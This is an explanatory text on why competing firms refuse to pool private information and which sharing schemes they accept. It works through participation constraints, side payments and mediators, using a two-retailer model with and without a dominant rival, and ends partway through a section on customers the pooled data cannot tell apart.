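# Why competing firms refuse to pool private information, and which sharing schemes they accept

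## Why rivals may not pool what they know

Each firm usually knows something useful that its rivals do not, such as its own costs, a forecast of next season's demand, or its customers' purchase history. Economists call this *private information*. It is often more useful when combined, since two rough forecasts make a better one and two partial customer records may add up to a complete one. Under *full pooling*, every firm gives all its private information to all the others. Under *selective sharing*, firms share only some of the information, share it with only some firms, or share it only with some probability.

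A firm keeps the information it shares, but sharing can strengthen its rivals. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* that the largest technical gains from exchanging data are between close competitors, who also have the most to fear from a stronger rival. Two firms that serve the same customers face nearly the same prediction problems, so each one's data is more useful to the other than data from an unrelated trade.

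*A European strategy for data* (European Commission, 2020) reported that data sharing between companies had not taken off at sufficient scale despite its economic potential, and gave "the fear of losing a competitive edge" as one reason. It also listed companies' lack of trust that others would keep to contracts about the data, uneven bargaining power, the risk that outsiders would misappropriate the data, and unclear law on who could do what with data that several parties had created together. Better contracts and clearer law could remove many of these other obstacles, but they would do little to ease the fear of losing a competitive edge, because a rival can cause that loss while using the data exactly as agreed.

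### What sharing does to a firm

Pooling information affects a firm's profit by improving both its own decisions and its rivals'. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) separates these two effects for firms that train predictive models on customer data. It models a firm's profit as its market share (the chance that a new customer visits the firm) multiplied by its precision (the chance that a visitor accepts the firm's offer). More data always raises precision, but market share depends on how the firm's precision compares with its rivals'. A firm that pools data can therefore lose market share even as its precision improves, so its profit can rise or fall.

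A firm can benefit when its rivals become better informed. Currarini and Feri, in the survey chapter *Information sharing in oligopoly* (an oligopoly is a market with few sellers), trace many older results to two facts that the economist Michael Raith established in 1996 for a standard linear model. First, a firm gains, on average, when its rivals learn more about that firm's own costs or demand. Second, when a rival learns more about its own costs or demand, the effect on the firm depends on how their choices interact. The firm's expected profit rises if the choices are *strategic complements*, meaning that a firm's best response to a rival's higher action is to raise its own, as is usual with prices. It falls if they are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that the best response is to lower its own, as is usual with quantities of output. Competition alone therefore does not explain a refusal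 to share, and the explanation has to come from the particular market.

### Two kinds of refusal

Let M stand for a sharing scheme and U_i(M) for the profit that firm i expects under it. Let v_i stand for the profit the firm expects if it refuses, which is its *outside option*. The scheme satisfies *individual rationality*, or the participation constraint, if

U_i(M) ≥ v_i for every firm i.

A scheme that enriches nine firms and costs the tenth a little fails this test.

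Two totals help sort the failures. *Joint profit* is the sum of the competing firms' profits. *Total surplus* is joint profit plus what consumers gain from buying, which is the value they put on the goods minus what they pay.

The invented figures below describe two markets, each with a firm A and a firm B. In the fixed-price market, neither firm can change its prices, so better information only helps a firm offer customers what they want. In the price-cutting market, each firm can set a separate price for each customer, so a firm that learns which customers are loyal to its rival can tempt them away with discounts.

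| | Firm A | Firm B | Joint profit | Consumers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (either market) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Fixed-price market, full pooling | 50 | 70 | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Fixed-price market, selective sharing | 64 | 48 | 112 | 56 | 168 |
| Price-cutting market, full pooling | 45 | 35 | 80 | 90 | 170 |

Suppose for now that if either firm refuses to pool, both earn the profits in the no-sharing row, v_A = 60 and v_B = 40. In the fixed-price market, full pooling raises joint profit by 20, but A refuses because its own profit would fall from 60 to 50. Perhaps A had the better data, and pooling removes that advantage. B can persuade A to pool with a *side payment*, money that one firm pays another in return for information. The payment must be at least 10 to cover A's loss, and at most 30, which is B's gain from pooling. If B pays 20, A ends up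 with 70 and B with 50.

Selective sharing is the other remedy. In the table, it leaves both firms better off without any payment between them, but their joint profit is 8 below the maximum. Some selective schemes, however, reach the same joint profit as full pooling. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) constructs such schemes for two retailers who each know part of a customer's taste. In its model, full pooling can raise the retailers' combined profit and still leave one of them worse off.

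The price-cutting market is a harder case. Consumers gain 40 from full pooling and the firms lose 20 between them, so total surplus rises by 20, and still neither firm will agree. No payment between A and B can change this. To see why, let t_i be the money firm i receives, negative if it pays. Payments between the firms cancel out, so the t_i sum to zero. Each firm accepts only if U_i(M) + t_i ≥ v_i, and adding these conditions over all the firms makes the payments vanish:

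ΣU_i(M) ≥ Σv_i.

Here that would require 80 ≥ 100. Conversely, if joint profit under the scheme reaches the sum of the outside options, the firms can guarantee each member its v_i and divide any remainder. Currarini and Feri use the same logic to define a stable agreement between two firms, because only the sum of their profits matters once the two can pay each other.

*Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022) models two sellers who set personalised prices. When they pool all their data, the market becomes more efficient and consumers benefit, but fiercer competition lowers the sellers' profits. Consumers gain more than the sellers lose, so in principle they could pay the sellers to share, but consumers seldom bargain collectively. The remaining options are for the sellers to find a selective scheme that raises their profits, or for a legislator to require full pooling.

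Papers in this literature define "welfare" differently. Colin-Mourre and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the firms' profits. They prove that full pooling maximises it, but call full cooperation highly unlikely in practice. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* likewise defines retailer welfare as the joint profit of the two small retailers. In Liu and Rahimian's *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026), the platform maximises total surplus, which includes consumer surplus. In the price-cutting market, pooling lowers the firms' joint profit from 100 to 80 but raises total surplus from 150 to 170. When prices are flexible, the choice of measure can therefore determine whether pooling counts as a gain or a loss. It matters less when prices are fixed and better predictions benefit the firms in aggregate as well as their customers.

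### What a firm gets by refusing

So far we have assumed that one firm's refusal cancels the scheme for everyone. That is natural with two firms, since an exchange needs both. With three or more, v_i depends on what the other firms do after a refusal.

Suppose a third firm, C, enters the fixed-price market, and A still earns 60 if nobody shares and 50 if everybody pools. If A refuses to join, B and C may pool without it, leaving A with only its own data against two better-informed rivals. If A would then earn 45, its outside option has dropped from 60 to 45, and it joins a pool that leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody shared. In the price-cutting market, every firm can end up worse off in this way, because each joins to avoid doing even worse as the only outsider. The proof that payments cannot help still holds there, but the outside options no longer need to add up to 100, so the firms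 may join without any payment.

The rules on access matter as much as the rivals' response. A's 45 depends on *reciprocal access*, the rule that only firms that contribute information receive the pooled result. Liu and Rahimian adopt this rule for producers who each hold a forecast of demand, and test whether a firm would leave if all the others kept pooling. If B and C instead published their data openly, A could use it, keep its own data secret and perhaps earn 65, in which case it would refuse to share. Currarini and Feri call models with reciprocal access "contractual" and those in which a secretive firm still receives the others' disclosures "strategic".

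Theorists also disagree about how hostile a response to assume when a firm refuses to share. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz mainly take v_i to be the profit a retailer would earn with no sharing, but they allow two other readings. In one, the rival punishes a refusal with whatever strategy hurts the refuser most. In the other, v_i also reflects things outside the model, such as a firm's size or customer base. Tang and colleagues study groups of firms that break away together, and assume the worst case for such a group, in which the remaining firms share everything among themselves. This is a cautious assumption for a group thinking of leaving, but it favors the scheme, because some agreements will look stable only because of a threat that the remaining firms might not carry out, since full pooling could hurt them too.

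### Mediators, honest reports and timing

Selective sharing usually needs a *mediator*, a trusted third party or protocol that collects the firms' information and determines what each firm learns. It could be a cloud company that already stores the firms' records, or a cryptographic procedure that the firms run between themselves. The mediator may send a firm a piece of a rival's data, or just recommend which product to offer or what price to charge.

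To calculate U_i(M) or v_i, a theorist has to predict what firms do when each has only some of the relevant information. The standard prediction is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each firm maximizes its expected profit given its own information and the others' strategies. A strategy specifies an action for every piece of information the firm might have. v_i is usually firm i's expected profit in such an equilibrium of the market without the scheme.

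Individual rationality makes firms willing to join a scheme. *Incentive compatibility* requires that, once they have joined, each firm finds it best to follow the scheme's rules, given that the others do. One such rule is to follow the mediator's recommendations. A mediator might steer two bookshops towards different titles so that together they attract more customers, but the shop with the less popular title could work out what had happened and offer the bestseller anyway. Another rule is to report honestly. A firm that profits when its rivals charge more might exaggerate its own demand, hoping that the mediator will then recommend higher prices to them.

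Papers differ in whether they require both honesty and obedience. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume honest reports and require only obedience. They argue that a service provider often already has the true data, and that a firm would eventually notice if a partner's false data spoiled the recommendations. This is plausible for sales records but less so for a manager's hunch about next year. Dai and Merotto (2026) require both in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, so they must also rule out the possibility that a firm gains by lying to the mediator and then ignoring its advice.

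Whether a firm joins a sharing scheme also depends on when it decides. A firm decides *ex ante* if it commits before learning its private information, and at the *interim* stage if it knows its own information but not yet the others'. Suppose a firm's demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the scheme, it earns 90 if demand is strong and 30 if it is weak, an average of 60. With the scheme, it earns 80 or 50, an average of 65. The firm joins if it decides ex ante, but if it already knows that demand is strong, it stays out because joining would lower its earnings from 90 to 80.

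Most of the research that Currarini and Feri survey deals with the ex ante case, in which firms decide whether to share before they learn their private information. This case is also simpler because a firm's decision reveals nothing about what it will learn. If a firm already knows its costs and refuses to share them, its rivals may guess that they are high.

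## Two retailers who each know part of a customer's taste

In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz study two retailers who must decide whether to share data before they know which customer will come. In their opening example, as in the fixed-price market, pooling would raise joint profit, but one firm still refuses. The example does not yet include the Amazon of the title, a large rival that already knows every customer's taste.

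The retailers sell two goods, g0 and g1, and each customer wants only one of them. Two yes-or-no facts about the customer, written as two bits, determine which one. Customers of types 00 and 11 want g0, and customers of types 01 and 10 want g1. Retailer 1 sees only the first bit and Retailer 2 only the second, so they can be sure which good a customer wants only by pooling their bits.

Each retailer offers the customer one good. The customer buys only the good they want, and picks a seller at random if both offer it. A sale earns the seller 1, and a failed offer costs nothing. All profits below are expected profits per customer.

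The shares of types 00, 01, 10 and 11 are α, β, γ and δ, and the paper assumes that α > 2β ≥ 2γ > 4δ. Shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04 meet this condition.

### What each retailer earns alone

Without sharing, each retailer does best by offering g0 if its bit is 0 and g1 if its bit is 1. This rule is *dominant*, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. For example, if Retailer 1's bit is 0, the customer is type 00 (share 0.60) or type 01 (share 0.25). Offering g0 is worth at least 0.30, since at worst Retailer 1 splits the type-00 customers with Retailer 2. Offering g1 is worth at most 0.25, when Retailer 1 has the type-01 customers to itself, so g0 is better whatever Retailer 2 offers.

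The other three cases go the same way. When Retailer 1's bit is 1, offering g1 is worth at least 0.055 and offering g0 at most 0.04. Retailer 2 compares 0.30 with 0.11 when its bit is 0, and 0.125 with 0.04 when its bit is 1. The rule leads to these sales:

| Type | Share | Wants | Retailer 1 offers | Retailer 2 offers | Retailer 1 earns | Retailer 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.60 | g0 | g0 | g0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
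| 01 | 0.25 | g1 | g0 | g1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | g1 | g1 | g0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.04 | g0 | g1 | g1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Type-11 customers buy nothing, because each retailer sees a 1 and offers the wrong good.

### Why Retailer 2 refuses to pool

If the retailers pooled their bits, both would make the right offer to every customer and earn 0.50. Joint profit would rise from 0.96 to 1, but Retailer 2's profit would fall from 0.55 to 0.50, so it refuses.

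Pooling brings Retailer 2 half of the type-10 customers, worth 0.055, and half of the type-11 customers, worth 0.02. But Retailer 2 also gives up half of the type-01 customers, whom it used to have to itself, a loss of 0.125. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's condition for refusal is α/2 + β > 1/2. Since the four shares add up to 1, this is the same as β > γ + δ, which means that Retailer 2 refuses when the customers it alone serves outnumber those it gets wrong.

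*Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) describes a more extreme case, in which players are looking for a gold mine and each knows an interval that contains it. If one player's interval lies inside another's, the better-informed player learns nothing from an exchange. Retailer 2 does get something in return, but not enough to make sharing worthwhile.

Prices are fixed, so joint profit is the share of customers who get at least one right offer. A second right offer to the same customer only moves half a sale from one retailer to the other. Under full pooling, only the shared information about type-11 customers raises joint profit.

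### Three schemes that both retailers accept

The most obvious remedy is a side payment. Retailer 1 gains 0.09 from full pooling and Retailer 2 loses 0.05, so any payment from Retailer 1 to Retailer 2 between 0.05 and 0.09 leaves neither worse off. This works only if pooling raises joint profit, which it doesn't always do. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Selling Data to a Competitor*, find that when a firm sells all of its consumer data to a rival, the two firms' combined profit can fall, in which case no price for the whole data set suits both. Selling only some consumers' data can still leave both better off.

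The second remedy needs no money. Both retailers give their bits to a mediator, who passes the data on only if the customer is of type 11 and otherwise stays silent. When they receive the data, both retailers offer g0 and split a sale that neither used to make. When the mediator is silent, they can infer that the type is not 11, but neither changes its offer. If Retailer 1's bit is 0, it already knew this. If its bit is 1, it now knows that the type is 10, and the right offer is g1, which it would have made anyway. The same holds for Retailer 2. Each retailer therefore keeps its old profit and gains 0.02, for totals of 0.43 and 0.57.

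The paper's general mediator instead always recommends the right good to Retailer 2, which has the higher outside option. It recommends the right good to Retailer 1 with probability about 0.655, and otherwise recommends the good that Retailer 1 would have guessed from its own bit.

The figure of 0.655 comes from Retailer 2's outside option, which is 0.55. Retailer 2 is now right about every customer, so it earns 1 when Retailer 1 is wrong and 1/2 when Retailer 1 is right. For Retailer 2 to earn 0.55, Retailer 1 has to be wrong for 10% of customers. On its own, Retailer 1 guesses right for types 00 and 10 and wrong for the other 29% of customers. The mediator must therefore correct 19 out of every 29 mistakes, or about 0.655 of them. Retailer 1 is then right for 90% of customers and earns 1/2 on each, because Retailer 2 is also right, for a total of 0.45.

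Retailer 1 follows the mediator's advice even though it knows that the mediator sometimes recommends Retailer 1's own guess instead of the truth. Suppose Retailer 1's bit is 0, so its own guess is g0. If the mediator recommends g1, the customer must want g1. If the mediator recommends g0, the customer wants g0 with probability about 0.87, up from 0.71 without any advice.

| Scheme | Retailer 1 | Retailer 2 | Joint profit |
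|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Full pooling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full pooling, Retailer 1 pays 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Mediator who speaks only for type 11 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| General mediator | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Every customer finds the right good under each of the last four schemes, so total surplus is also the same, and the two selective schemes lose no surplus. They differ only in who gets the extra 0.04. The type-11 mediator splits it evenly, while the general mediator gives all of it to Retailer 1 and leaves Retailer 2 no better or worse off, as a side payment of 0.05 does.

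Retailer 2 would prefer the type-11 mediator. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz object to it because its design depends on what the retailers would offer on their own, whereas the general mediator needs only their data and their outside options. The general mediator can also work when a retailer has a better outside option. Suppose Retailer 2's outside option is 0.58, perhaps because it has a large customer base that the model leaves out. The type-11 mediator gives it only 0.57, so Retailer 2 refuses. The general mediator can correct 13 rather than 19 of every 29 mistakes, which gives Retailer 2 its 0.58 and still leaves Retailer 1 with 0.42.

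### The model with many goods and many types

The full model has a set Ω of customer types, and a customer of type ω wants the good g_ω. Each retailer's data form a *partition* of Ω, a division of the types into groups that do not overlap. When a customer of type ω arrives, Retailer i learns only which group the customer belongs to, written P_i(ω). In the two-bit example, Retailer 1 sees only the first bit, so its groups are {00, 01} and {10, 11}. Retailer 2's groups are {00, 10} and {01, 11}. For a type-01 customer, P_1(01) is {00, 01} and P_2(01) is {01, 11}.

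The retailers have *jointly complete information* if their two groups always have just one type in common, so that P_1(ω) ∩ P_2(ω) = {ω}. They agree on how common each type is before any customer arrives, and they share information about the current customer. Colin-Mourre and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which firms share training data for their predictive models before they meet any customers.

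Although the model sets the profit on every sale to 1, it can still represent customers who differ in value. If one type of customer is worth three times as much as the rest, we can treat that type as three times as common without changing anything else in the analysis. But a given sale must be worth the same to both retailers, which Gradwohl and Tennenholtz list as a limitation of the model.

A mediator takes the two groups as input and sends each retailer a message, possibly chosen at random. We need only consider messages that recommend a good, because the mediator can replace any more detailed message with the offer the retailer would make after reading it. If either retailer declines to join, both get their outside options, v_1 and v_2. A mediator is *optimal* if it yields the highest joint profit among all mediators that satisfy individual rationality and incentive compatibility.

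Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which any acceptable mediator can exist. Let i be the retailer with the higher outside option and j the other one. Let a_j be the share of customers whom j gets right when it follows the best guess from its own data. A mediator that satisfies both constraints exists only if

v_1 + v_2 ≤ 1 and v_i ≤ 1 − a_j/2.

The first condition holds because joint profit can never exceed 1. The second holds because Retailer j can always ignore the mediator and follow its own best guess. That guess is right for a share a_j of customers, and j makes at least half a sale on each of them, so it earns at least a_j/2 whatever i does. Retailer i can therefore earn at most 1 − a_j/2. In the two-bit example a_1 is 0.71, so no mediator could give Retailer 2 more than 0.645, which is above its outside option of 0.55.

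When the outside options are the profits from an equilibrium without sharing, both conditions hold automatically. A mediator can satisfy both constraints by recommending that each retailer do what it would have done without sharing, although this achieves nothing.

According to Theorem 2, the two conditions are also sufficient, and the general mediator is optimal whenever they hold. If v_i is at most 1/2, the mediator recommends the right good to both retailers, which amounts to full pooling and gives each of them 1/2. If v_i is above 1/2, it always recommends the right good to i, and recommends the right good to j with probability

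p = (2 − 2v_i − a_j) / (1 − a_j).

Otherwise it recommends j's own best guess.

The proof repeats the example's arithmetic in symbols. Retailer j is right with probability p + (1 − p)a_j = 2 − 2v_i. Whenever it is right, it splits the sale with i, so it earns half of that, or 1 − v_i. Every customer is served, so joint profit is 1 and i earns v_i. Since v_1 + v_2 ≤ 1, j's profit of 1 − v_i is at least v_j, and both retailers join. Retailer i obeys because offering the right good is dominant. Retailer j obeys because its rival is never wrong, so it earns the most by being right as often as possible, and the recommended good is always the most likely to be right given what j knows. No other mediator can do better, because joint profit cannot exceed 1.

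To be a probability, p must lie between 0 and 1. It is at least 0 exactly when v_i ≤ 1 − a_j/2, the second condition in Theorem 1, and below 1 exactly when v_i > 1/2. As i's outside option rises from 1/2 towards its upper limit, the mediator tells j less and less. At the limit, it tells j nothing new, and data flow only from j to i.

With more than two retailers, the paper generalises the type-11 mediator instead. The mediator works out what each retailer would have offered in equilibrium. If at least one of those offers is right, it recommends that every retailer make its usual offer. If all of them are wrong, it tells every retailer the right good. No retailer loses by this, and every customer gets a right offer. A retailer also has no reason to abandon its usual offer when the mediator recommends it, because the mediator has already removed the cases in which every retailer's offer was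 wrong.

### Why only the participation constraint binds

When the retailers' information is jointly complete, incentive compatibility does not reduce their joint profit. The mediator can work out what each customer wants. A retailer that learns the right good wants to offer it, and doing so never lowers joint profit. The obstacle to full pooling is Retailer 2's participation constraint, which the mediator satisfies by changing how the retailers divide the profit.

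This changes if some customers remain indistinguishable after the retailers combine their data. Suppose 80% of such a group want one good and 20% want another. Joint profit would be highest if the retailers offered different goods, since every customer would then buy. But a retailer earns more from half of the popular good's buyers (0.40) than from all of the other good's buyers (0.20), so both offer the popular good and the 20% who want the other good buy nothing. A mediator could not expect either retailer to obey a request to offer the less popular good.

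Full pooling can then reduce joint profit even though prices are fixed. In one of Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's examples, with numbers filled in, half of all customers certainly want g0. In the other half, 20% want g0 and 80% want g1. Retailer 1 can tell the two halves apart and Retailer 2 cannot. Without sharing, Retailer 2 offers g0 to everyone, while Retailer 1 offers g0 to the first half and g1 to the second. Every customer gets the right offer from at least one retailer, and joint profit is 1. After full pooling, Retailer 2 also offers g1 to the second half, so the 20% of that half who want g0 go unserved and joint profit falls to 0.90. No side payment can make pooling worthwhile for both retailers, because there is no joint gain to divide.

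In the two-bit example, mistakes also cost the retailers nothing, which makes sharing look more attractive than it may be elsewhere. Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, consider firms whose predictions stay imperfect and whose errors cost money, such as lenders deciding whether to approve a loan. The firms can share what they learned from past customers, their predictions about new ones, both, or neither. If a bad loan costs as much as a good loan earns, sharing nothing is the best of these options that both lenders will accept. After full sharing, both would follow the more accurate lender's prediction. Their combined profit would depend on that prediction alone, so the more accurate lender would give up part of its profit and get nothing in return. If the two lenders are equally accurate, each one's prediction improves the other's,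 and Gafni and colleagues find that full sharing is best.

### If prices can change

Fixed prices are realistic in some markets. Colin-Mourre and colleagues got their test data from a service that recommends hotels. The hotels set their own prices, so the service competes only on how well it matches guests to hotels. Search engines, another of their examples, usually charge users nothing.

Ordinary shops can cut their prices, so a customer with two right offers would take the cheaper one instead of choosing at random. A second right offer would then lower the price as well as move half a sale. Full pooling creates a second right offer for every customer who lacked one, so price competition would hurt it most, and the side payment that depends on full pooling may stop working. The type-11 mediator would probably be affected least, because it creates competition only for customers who used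 to buy nothing.

### If a retailer can lie

The paper assumes that retailers who join hand over their true data, but in the two-bit example a retailer can gain by lying. Suppose Retailer 1 reports the opposite of its true bit for every customer. Flipping one bit always changes which good the customer wants, so the general mediator gets every customer wrong, and Retailer 2 sells nothing if it follows the advice. Retailer 1 offers the opposite of what the mediator recommends to it. It is right about 90% of customers and sells to them without competition from Retailer 2, so it earns 0.90 instead of the 0.45 it would earn by reporting honestly.

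The simpler type-11 mediator looks safer against lying than the general one, because it gives a dishonest retailer less to exploit. Retailer 1's best lie here is to report a 1 every time. When a type-01 customer comes, the mediator announces type 11 and Retailer 2 offers g0. Retailer 1 knows that its own bit is really 0, so it offers g1 and takes the sale. Its profit rises from 0.43 to 0.68, while Retailer 2's falls from 0.57 to 0.32.

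Both lies are easy to detect. The first leaves Retailer 2 with no sales, and the second makes the mediator announce type 11 for 29% of customers instead of 4%. This supports Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's argument that a cheated partner would notice and leave, although a retailer that lied about one customer in fifty would be much harder to catch. They also sketch a more direct check for the case in which both outside options are below 1/2. A mediator who can see the retailers' offers can identify a liar, because an honest retailer has no reason to depart from the recommended good. The check would also work in the two-bit example, since Retailer 1 profits from either lie only by ignoring the recommendation that follows. In the basic model, however, the mediator cannot see these offers.

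Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) studied this problem before this model existed, in *Non-cooperative computation*. In their setting, agents each hold one input to a function and report it, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre that computes the result and sends it back.

### If there is no one to trust

A mediator who sees both retailers' data could leak it or favour one side. The retailers might prefer to exchange messages directly, but two players are too few for plain conversation to replace a mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) recounts a result by Forges and Bárány that four or more players can reach by talk alone any Nash equilibrium they could reach with a mediator.

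*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) sets out more general conditions for n players, when groups of up to k players may deviate together for gain and up to t others may behave in any way at all. If n ≤ 3k + 3t, talk alone cannot in general replace the mediator unless the players know one another's payoffs. This limit applies to two self-interested retailers, for whom n = 2, k = 1 and t = 0. But if the players have limited computing power, encrypted messages can come as close as desired to what a mediator does when n > k + 3t, a condition the two retailers meet. The time this takes can depend on their payoffs and on how close they want to get. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin also applied cryptography to the problem of replacing a mediator in two-player games.

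A protocol for the general mediator would have to combine two bits, run the lottery so that neither retailer could rig it, and hide from Retailer 1 whether it had received the truth or its own guess.

Even then, whichever retailer learns the answer first can stop replying. In the two-bit example, the right good depends on whether the two bits are equal or different, a function known as exclusive-or. No two-party protocol for this function can guarantee that either both parties get the answer or neither does.

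Halpern and Teague studied agents whose preferences are much like those of rival retailers. Each agent wants most to learn the answer, and then wants as few others as possible to learn it. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a fixed running time works for such agents. The sender of the last message gains nothing by sending it, and once everyone expects it not to come, the message before it becomes the last. They also showed that randomised protocols can avoid this problem, with a running time that varies but is constant on average.

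## The same retailers against a larger rival that knows everything

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz next add the "Amazon" of their title, a giant seller that knows every customer's type. It always offers the right good, because a right offer makes at least a third of a sale on average and a wrong one makes none. The two small retailers still see one bit each, and a customer with several right offers still picks among them at random. A small retailer therefore averages half a sale when only it and the giant offer the right good, and a third when all three do.

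With the shares used so far, the small retailers still do best by making their usual offers. Without sharing, the three sellers earn:

| Type | Share | Who is right | Retailer 1 | Retailer 2 | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.60 | all three | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 01 | 0.25 | Retailer 2, giant | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.11 | Retailer 1, giant | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 11 | 0.04 | giant | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
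| Total | 1.00 | | 0.255 | 0.325 | 0.420 |

Full pooling gives each of the three sellers a profit of one third. Retailer 2, which previously refused to pool, now accepts because its profit rises from 0.325 to 0.333.

The larger rival makes exclusive customers less valuable. When the two retailers had the market to themselves, a customer whom only Retailer 2 understood was worth a whole sale to it, and sharing its information about that customer with Retailer 1 reduced this to half a sale. Now such a customer is worth half a sale, and sharing reduces this to a third, a loss of only a sixth. Sharing also raises the two retailers' combined sales from a half to two thirds, because they make two of the three right offers instead of one of two.

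If Retailer 2 pools, it loses a sixth of the type-01 customers, or about 0.042. It gains a third of the type-10 and type-11 customers, whom it used to get wrong, or 0.050. In general, Retailer 2 accepts if β ≤ 2(γ + δ). Without the giant the condition was β ≤ γ + δ, so Retailer 2 will now pool with up to twice as many exclusive customers at stake.

The giant already serves everyone, so sharing creates no new sales. At fixed prices, total surplus stays the same whatever the retailers do, and everything they gain comes from the giant. An argument for encouraging them to share would have to rely on a benefit outside the model, such as keeping small sellers in business. From here on, joint profit means the combined profit of the two small retailers only.

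### How refusal can return

If the shares change to 0.60, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.03, Retailer 2 has more customers to itself and gets fewer wrong. Without sharing, it earns 0.34 and Retailer 1 earns 0.245. Full pooling would still give each of them a third, so Retailer 2 refuses again.

The optimal mediator is the general mediator with different probabilities. It fully informs Retailer 2, and tells Retailer 1 the right good with probability 0.27/0.31, or about 0.87. On its own, Retailer 1 is right for 69% of customers. The mediator corrects 27 of every 31 mistakes, raising that share to 96%. Retailer 1 earns a third of a sale on each of those customers, an average of 0.32 sales per customer overall. Retailer 2 earns the same 0.32 plus half a sale on each of the remaining 4%, for a total of 0.34.

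| Scheme | Retailer 1 | Retailer 2 | Joint profit | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.245 | 0.340 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Mediator who speaks only for type 11 | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Optimal mediator | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.660 | 0.340 |
| Full pooling | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Full pooling, Retailer 1 pays 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Without the giant, side payments and selective sharing could both achieve the highest possible joint profit, but here only side payments can. A payment of about 0.007 makes full pooling acceptable, while the optimal mediator withholds some information from Retailer 1 and so loses 0.007 of joint profit.

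The optimal mediator maximizes joint profit, but Retailer 2 earns only what it would have earned without sharing its data. Under the type-11 mediator, it would earn 0.35. If Retailer 2 insists on that amount, a mediator can provide it by correcting only 21 of every 31 mistakes. Retailer 1 then earns 0.30, compared with 0.255 under the type-11 mediator.

### The best scheme as a linear program

To find the optimal scheme for any number of goods and types, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz reduce a mediator to three numbers. Let x_1 be the share of customers for whom Retailer 1 is right and Retailer 2 is wrong, x_2 the share for whom the reverse holds, and y the share for whom both are right. The problem is then a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums:

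maximise (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 2y/3

subject to x_1/2 + y/3 ≥ v_1, x_2/2 + y/3 ≥ v_2, x_1 + x_2 + y ≤ 1, and x_1, x_2, y ≥ 0.

The first two constraints are the retailers' participation constraints. The program leaves out incentive compatibility, so its solution is an upper limit on what a mediator can achieve.

Suppose each retailer has a customer that only it and the giant understand, and the two retailers trade what they know about these customers. Each loses a sixth of a sale on its own customer and gains a third of a sale on the other's, so both gain a sixth of a sale overall. Without the giant, each would lose half a sale and gain half a sale, so neither would benefit. The retailers should therefore keep trading until at most one of them has customers that the other doesn't understand. That retailer is i, which has the higher outside option.

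Retailer i can then share its data on its remaining exclusive customers for nothing in return. For each customer shared, i loses a sixth of a sale and retailer j gains a third, so joint profit rises. If v_i is at most 1/3, sharing can continue until both know everything and joint profit reaches 2/3. Otherwise, it must stop when i's profit falls to v_i. The stronger firm's participation constraint binds because, as long as i earns more than v_i, the pair could gain by giving j a little more information.

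When the constraint binds, x_i + y = 1 and x_i/2 + y/3 = v_i, which gives y = 3 − 6v_i and a joint profit of 1 − v_i. The joint profit also follows directly from the fact that the three profits add up to 1. Retailer i and the giant are both right about every customer, so each earns v_i, which leaves 1 − 2v_i for j. Raising i's outside option by 0.01 lowers j's profit by 0.02 and joint profit by 0.01. Without the giant, a higher outside option changed only how the two retailers divided their joint profit.

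Theorem 3 gives the limits within which an acceptable mediator can exist. As before, a_j is the share of customers whom j gets right using only its own data. The conditions are

v_i ≤ 1/2 − a_j/6 and v_j ≤ 1 − 2v_i.

The first condition describes i's best possible outcome, in which i knows everything and j learns nothing new. Retailer j would still be right for a share a_j of customers, and i would earn a third on those and half on the rest. With the second set of shares, this limit is 0.385, above Retailer 2's 0.34. The second condition is that j must accept what is left after i and the giant each take v_i.

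Theorem 4 shows that these conditions are also sufficient. The general mediator achieves the optimum, except that it now stops short of full pooling once v_i is above 1/3 instead of 1/2. Beyond that point, it tells j the right good with probability

p = (3 − 6v_i − a_j) / (1 − a_j).

Both retailers obey, for the same reasons as before, so incentive compatibility costs nothing and the program's upper limit is attainable.

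According to Theorem 5, every optimal mediator either fully informs both retailers, or fully informs one of them and leaves that retailer with exactly its outside option. Without the giant, the type-11 mediator was optimal even though it fully informed neither retailer.

Pooling is harder to sustain with more small retailers. If there are n of them and all know everything, each earns 1/(n + 1), so they all accept full pooling only if none would earn more on its own. With nine retailers, each would earn 0.1 from full pooling, so one that earns 0.12 on its own would refuse. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz leave open which scheme would then be best.

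### Customers whom the pooled data cannot tell apart

If some customers look alike even in the combined data, both retailers may offer them the same popular good, as in the earlier 80-to-20 example. A *segment* is a group of customers who look alike in the combined data. Let f_1 be the share of a segment that wants its most popular good, and f_2 the share that wants the second most popular.

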